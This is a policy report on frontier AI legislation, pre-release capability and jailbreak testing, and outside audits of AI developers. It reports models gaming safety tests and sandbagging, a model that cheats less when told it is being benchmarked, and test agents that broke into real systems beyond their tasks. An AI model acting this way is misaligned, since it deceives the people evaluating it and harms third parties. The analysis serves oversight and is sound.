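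On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The provisions described here are from July, so some may change. One possible addition is containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the systems its developer has set aside for it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, asked for language on this in August after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

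### Whether Washington should override the states

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

In December 2025, a White House executive order sought to discourage state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The administration argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a more practical case, with co-sponsor Scott Peters calling for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan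 FRONTIER Act*).

The three states copied one another's definitions, so a company that complies in California has done much of the work of complying in New York. This weakens the patchwork argument for a federal law in this case. A stronger argument is that a state can't order a model off the national market or read classified intelligence about who is trying to steal the model.

The opposing worry is that Congress will replace the state rules with too little. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). That would also have removed a California rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), read the draft as a threat to all three frontier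 laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July bill moved in that direction. It would let states regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue developers under the federal act. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so the override would be permanent.

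Under the July text, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. But the section overriding state law has no start date of its own, so it would normally take effect when the President signed the bill. California might then be unable to enforce its framework rules for up to a year before the federal ones began. Adding a sentence to delay the override could fix this.

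Congress is unlikely to settle the matter before control changes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. New committee chairs could then rewrite the section on state law or hold hearings to question the administration about its unpublished framework. The Center for American Progress has asked for such hearings, in the next Congress if this one won't hold them. But the President can still veto a bill, and his June order remains in place without a vote. The New York and Illinois laws will also have taken effect on 1 January, so the new Congress would be overriding rules that companies had already prepared to follow.

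### A developer just below the thresholds

Suppose a company earned $480 million last year and has spent $900 million on AI over the past three years. It trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten per cent below the American threshold, and the model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software.

This company is not a frontier developer under California's SB 53, so it does not have to publish a report, adopt a framework or disclose an incident, even if a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act follow the same approach. In Europe the model is nine times over the threshold, so the full set of duties applies, but only if the company offers it there. China would require an assessment before the company opened a chatbot to the Chinese public.

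The executive order fits this company better than any of the American statutes because its criterion is what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. The NSA's tests might well identify the model as dangerous, but the company would first have to volunteer for them.

Now suppose the company trains the model for longer and reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It becomes a frontier developer under California's SB 53 and must publish a report and disclose incidents. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, and the company's $480 million in revenue is too low to make it one, so it faces no fine under the act for ignoring these duties. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day in the same situation, but it would not require a framework or an audit until the company had spent another $100 million.

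Legislators have reason to exempt smaller companies, since compliance costs money and most small developers pose little danger. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new company with rich investors and no customers can train a very capable model. This is presumably why the FRONTIER Act also counts spending and sets its revenue threshold so low.

Compute is a better guide, but it becomes less reliable over time because more efficient training lets companies build equally capable models with less of it. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must take such advances into account when reviewing the thresholds every two years, but can only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could do in 2029 what the best models do today, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The European Commission, however, can already designate a model that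 falls below its threshold.

People who alter someone else's model are even harder to cover. If the imagined company published its model's weights, a user could download them and train away the refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer by the compute it used to train a model, so this user would probably not count as one. The European Commission's guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change used more than a third of the original compute. Criminal law would apply to what the user did with the altered model, but AI regulators would probably not know the model existed.

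### Models used only inside the company

The voluntary American scheme largely misses models that a developer keeps for its own staff, because the government gets access before a release to trusted partners. If the company plans no release, the 30-day access period does not start.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The Medicare break-in began as internal research but affected another country's health system, so a regulator could argue either that the exemption applies or that it doesn't.

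California handles internal use better. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state some warning, although the company does the assessing and the summary stays confidential. The FRONTIER Act keeps the quarterly summaries. It also requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and has IVOs examine internal use at the very large ones. The Secretary could also suspend internal use, and so would have both the information and the power to act on it.

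Even so, these provisions deal mainly with accidents and models that escape control. If an employee used an unfiltered model to plan a fraud, the harm would fall far below the catastrophic threshold, so the company's own security staff would have to catch him.

### Military and intelligence use

Governments have largely exempted themselves. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude "lawful activity" of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer would not have to assess what the armed forces might do with its model. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer postpone its public report when it supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary.

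The usual defence is that armed forces already answer to the laws of war, military courts and legislatures, and that publishing details would help an enemy. These are fair reasons for secrecy towards the public, but weaker reasons for having no independent technical check. Current pressure is also towards faster adoption. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

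A supplier can try to set limits in its contract, but Anthropic's experience suggests this may be hard. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic tried to negotiate terms for providing AI for classified systems, and that the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

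The 2026 war with Iran shows how little outsiders can check. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

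Neither account describes a deliberate attack on a school, so the strike does not fit the definition of misuse. It is still relevant because it suggests that a developer may be unable to investigate how a military customer used its model. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time, yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision. If a developer can't find out how a customer used its model, it can't tell whether the customer kept to the contract.

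International rules for weapons may eventually fill part of this gap. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted making it so. The rules might also not cover a system like Maven if a person approves each strike.

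## Testing a model before release

The law requires some developers to test their models, and most large developers do so even when it doesn't. Two kinds of test are relevant to misuse. Capability tests measure whether a model gives real help with a dangerous task, and safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get that help from a model trained to refuse. A developer needs a good result on only one of them, because weak safeguards hardly matter if the model can't give useful help.

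### From a threat to a release decision

A capability test starts with a threat, such as a person with little training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Testers can't let anyone try that, so they pick harmless tasks that need the same skills. They test the model with its safeguards switched off and compare the result with an expert's score, or with the work of people who have only the internet. The developer then checks the result against a threshold it set beforehand. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary precautions, but one above it needs safeguards that work.

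To test the safeguards, the developer lists requests that the model should refuse, and a red team looks for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets the model to answer a wide range of those requests. The team records how long the search took and what share of the forbidden requests the model then answered. The developer fixes the weakness and, ideally, the team tries again. Nobody has established how many hours of resistance are enough. The answer depends on which attackers the developer set out to stop, since safeguards that take ten hours to break might stop an amateur but not an intelligence service.

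Companies publish test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on jailbreaks, the model's capabilities, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. But the company usually sets the risk threshold and decides whether to release the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), even the government's testers assess models against developers' own risk thresholds. A model with worrying results can therefore pass if the developer's threshold is lenient.

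### A laboratory trial, read twice

AI models do very well on written biology tests. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one researcher noted that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices to find out whether models that score this well also help people do laboratory work. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent.

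The AI group did seem better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. One possible reading is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

A reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND weakens that conclusion. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chats and notebooks from the stage in which participants joined pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 people succeeded, or 21 per cent of the 56, so poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people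 used the right pieces with the right method, which puts the success rate for the lab work itself as high as 41 per cent.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse when questions were badly worded. The 41 per cent figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful throughout. Even so, a trial of mid-2025 models can't show that the models on sale now are safe.

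Tests done at a computer already point to much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A version that was easier to use might help them more, even if it were no more capable. The AI Security Institute found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus by 4.7 (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no figures, so this claim is hard to compare with the trial's findings.

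Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what such numbers mean for the risk of an actual attack. The best available link is a survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its forecasters judged that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 trial makes any effect above 2.6-fold unlikely for the models it used. This is reassuring about those models, but the link to outbreak risk rests on opinion, and the evidence covers only novices. A trained virologist with bad intentions might get more help from the same model.

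Trials with people are also slow. Participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, so a company that waited for a trial like this would delay its model by most of a year.

### Hacking tests that models outgrew

Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The UK institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer Mythos completed every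 attack simulation the institute had at the time.

Once the best models pass a test every time, it can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. The AI Security Institute therefore built a harder test, Zero Energy. It is a company network with no planted way in, and experts had reviewed its security design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved it. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are able to do, not what a customer could get from them.

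An outside company found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Either there were few tasks at each level or the labels don't reliably reflect how difficult a task is for a model. Either way, it would be unwise to conclude much from the zeros at the highest difficulty level.

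Hacking tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and that its tests have not penalized models for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-defended bank. But a short test can also underestimate a model. When the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Criminals can spend longer than two weeks, or than the 30 days of the voluntary American scheme, and they can keep improving their tools after the release.

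Given these results, the developer of a leading model can hardly still argue that the model is too weak to help a hacker, so it has to justify release on the basis of its safeguards.

### How long the safeguards hold

By December 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but finding one had come to take much longer. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said at a panel in February 2026 that the institute's testers had needed minutes at the start of 2025 and seven to ten hours on the latest models (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026).

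Later results are mixed. In spring 2026 the institute's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, The Decoder reported. They could not verify OpenAI's final fix, so there was no outside confirmation that it worked. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two models withstood the testing, but the safeguards on the other two could be broken for less than the price of a cheap phone.

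| Model | Harm tested | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes; 98% success | AI Security Institute |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours; 89% success | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| Grok 4.5 | Chemical, biological, cyber | Broken for under $300 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
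| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological, cyber | Broken for under $300 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Chemical, biological, cyber | Held | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological, cyber | Held | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

Safeguards have improved unevenly. Developers have concentrated on biology, and other subjects lag behind. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute's testers also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Customers can therefore learn little about a model's safeguards against fraud or hacking from the biology result its developer advertises.

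These tests also measure how long experts take to break the safeguards. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, so safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break protect against most people. They protect less well once somebody publishes the method, because others can then copy it in minutes until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make that fix in copies it no longer controls. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by six to ten months. The gap was smaller in its later tests, which did not yet include rivals to Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

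Someone who jailbreaks a model may still fail to carry out an attack. The institute warns that its success rates measure whether the model complied, and that the answer might be wrong or too technical for a novice. However, it also found that jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and every one fails. This sounds like strong evidence. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is

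(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If *p* is 1 per cent, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but they can't rule out a rate of 0.9 or 0.5 per cent.

An attacker can keep trying after the testers have stopped, and software can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon if nobody closes the account. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A thousand attempts would produce about ten, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 20,000.

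If *n* attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Automated testing can make that many attempts, but human experts working by hand can't.

The 1 per cent is the highest rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be zero. But the calculation can understate the risk because it assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will try. The developer may learn little more from three hundred variations on one idea than from the first few. Attackers also learn from each failure, and a method that works once usually works again, as it did for the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025.

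### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would with a real user, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. The finding came from the laboratory Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

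A model that detects signs of a misuse test might refuse a request it would otherwise answer, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which is called sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but in December 2025 it had no evidence of a model attempting it unprompted.

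Recent experiments suggest that a model can behave quite differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

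OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description and a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since that sentence revealed what the benchmark measured.

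Both experiments studied how agents behave when working on their own, and neither measured whether a model would help a criminal. They do show that the problem is hard to correct for, because the error can be in either direction and varies between models. It should affect filters less than trained refusals, because many filters are separate programs that screen a request regardless of whether it comes from a tester.

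### When testing does harm

To find out how well a model can hack, testers want to give it the tools a real attacker would have. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

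The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The pause was sensible, but developers kept working during it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, and the institute published its Zero Energy results for that model on 1 December. The institute may have run other tests earlier, but a country that relied on one government laboratory to clear models before release would have had to choose in August between delaying every launch and allowing launches without the most demanding test. The safer set-up may also understate what a real attacker could get from an agent, because it restricts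 the agent's internet access.

### What two scientific reports concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is fairly encouraging about safeguards. Clare said he was surprised by how much good news there was, and his main example was that jailbreaking a model now takes longer. He added that skilled people can still get past safeguards and that developers behind the frontier apply them inconsistently. The report is less encouraging about evaluations, which it found often fail to predict how a model will perform in the real world because scores are inflated or test conditions differ too much from actual use.

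The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more pessimistic in July. Announcing the 40-member panel's preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) said that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users. He is also the first author of the February report, so the two reports are not wholly independent.

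Both positions can be true if safeguards are improving but capabilities are improving faster. The test results give this some support. Resistance to jailbreaks rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, though no later figure from the UK institute clearly shows a similar gain. Over the following year, models went from partial success at hacking simple simulated networks to solving the institute's hardest one. The comparison is rough because the fortyfold gain was in biology, and hours of resistance can't be compared directly with hacking scores. But a regulator ought to worry about a very capable model with safeguards that can be broken for $300, and two of the four models FAR.AI tested had such safeguards.

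The UN panel also pointed out that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The laboratory trial is an example, because although it was done carefully, people had largely stopped using the models it tested by the time it produced results.

### Proposed repairs

Lee Tiedrich, a professor who runs a consulting firm, argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) that experts and governments increasingly agree on the need to close the gap between test results and real performance, even where they disagree about regulation. Tiedrich says better tests would let governments decide faster and with more confidence, and would help businesses judge which systems to trust. They might also make trustworthy AI cheaper. The roadmap appeared on the OECD's AI policy site, but it is Tiedrich's own view and the OECD has not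 adopted it. The hope for faster decisions seems optimistic, because a clear test result changes nothing unless someone has to act on it.

FAR.AI's proposal is more concrete. Alongside its ranking, it published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that at least one leading developer already uses. A company that falls short can't easily claim that the standard is technically impossible, though it could still object to the cost or to the number of honest users the defences would turn away. The ranking also gives customers and insurers results from the same test for competing products, which they rarely have.

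If a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass it, and an attacker might learn from the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore does not disclose the details of its most dangerous tasks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the scoring and every result, but keep the questions secret and replace them often. Both governments and companies would have to trust whoever holds the questions. The institute and its counterparts in other countries are obvious candidates, and their international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared evaluation practice.

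Any standard will need frequent revision. Clare complained that many evaluations are fixed lists of questions, which date quickly and barely resemble a long conversation with a user. Researchers can cheaply update part of a slow trial by putting the old participants' questions to each new model and checking whether the answers have improved, instead of recruiting another 153 people. This won't show how well people carry out the advice, but it would give early warning that a reassuring result no longer holds.

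OpenAI has begun to track the difference between its agents' behaviour in tests and in real use. A developer could do the same for misuse by checking, after release, whether safeguards fail as rarely with customers as they did with the red team. This would most directly address the doubts about pre-release tests, but only the developer holds the records of real use, so outsiders would have to trust its account or inspect the records inside the company.

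## Auditing the company

An auditor's job is to inspect such records and examine the people and systems behind a model. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a red team could have attacked ChatGPT for months without finding the weakness. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself.

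### What a model test leaves out

To check whether safeguards are on, an auditor needs a list of every route to the model: the public chatbot, the service for programmers, the versions that other firms resell and whatever the staff use. The auditor then checks which filters run on each route, because an attacker can choose the least protected one. Where Anthropic keeps no record of a service's content, as with the one behind the virus researchers' platform, an auditor could ask how the company would investigate a customer who got past the filter.

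An auditor would also ask whether a thief could copy the model's weights and whether the company would notice. Auditors with deep access also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

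Minutes and interviews can show how a company makes its safety decisions and whether anyone objected. An auditor with this evidence could have confirmed or refuted British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled their safety staff before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Comparing public claims with internal records can also reveal differences that fall well short of lying. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers more certain than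 the company was.

Sometimes a company finds a problem while preparing for an outside review. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR in August found a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR hadn't yet reviewed the missed records, so the benefit came from having to hand them over.

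### How much assurance an audit gives

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the most detailed proposal for such audits. In it, AVERI's Miles Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
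| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company could give its auditor a list of ten services, all with working filters, and leave out an eleventh that has none. An auditor at the lowest level would probably test the ten and report that the safeguards were on. At AAL-2, the auditor might notice the eleventh in billing records or hear about it from an engineer. The auditor could be sure that no such service existed only at AAL-4, and nobody yet knows how to do an audit at that level, so every audit still depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

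Because findings go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues also want each one to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated checks would run in between.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would gain business if audits became normal. Their view of how much auditing the world needs is therefore not neutral, though this is no reason to dismiss the levels.

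### One review from scope to correction

A review METR published in May 2026 is narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues have in mind, but METR has made most of the process public.

The audit covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In that section, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

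METR received non-public material from Anthropic and reused some from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the older material: a report including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

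METR found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It ultimately agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

METR then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, with a list of the differences. It recommended that readers use the original, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice, because a company that fixes its errors before publication can otherwise look as if it never made them. METR also promised another review if the corrected report contained changes that affected its opinion, but it had no power to make Anthropic correct anything.

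### METR's verdict in October

Anthropic's next risk report, from August, drew a harsher response. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

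Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that their training is unlikely to have given them severe hidden faults, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if it had. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training.

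They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on models being weak gets less convincing with each release. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers had to take a lot on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it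 could and could not discuss.

On the same day, 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's review influenced this statement. If the review did contribute, this is the clearest sign so far that an outside review can change a company's official position.

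### Assessors inside the companies

Companies had begun to offer much closer access by then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

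Anthropic compares the six evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The arrangement is weaker than bank examination, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

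A month later, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table below, reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward, and interpretability means the study of a model's inner workings.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models and safety practices | Six staff; redactions but no veto |
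| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training, using interpretability | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase limited to that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid |

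In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, so the public will learn nothing new from the pilot about internal models, which the law covers least. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least ask OpenAI's managers about them.

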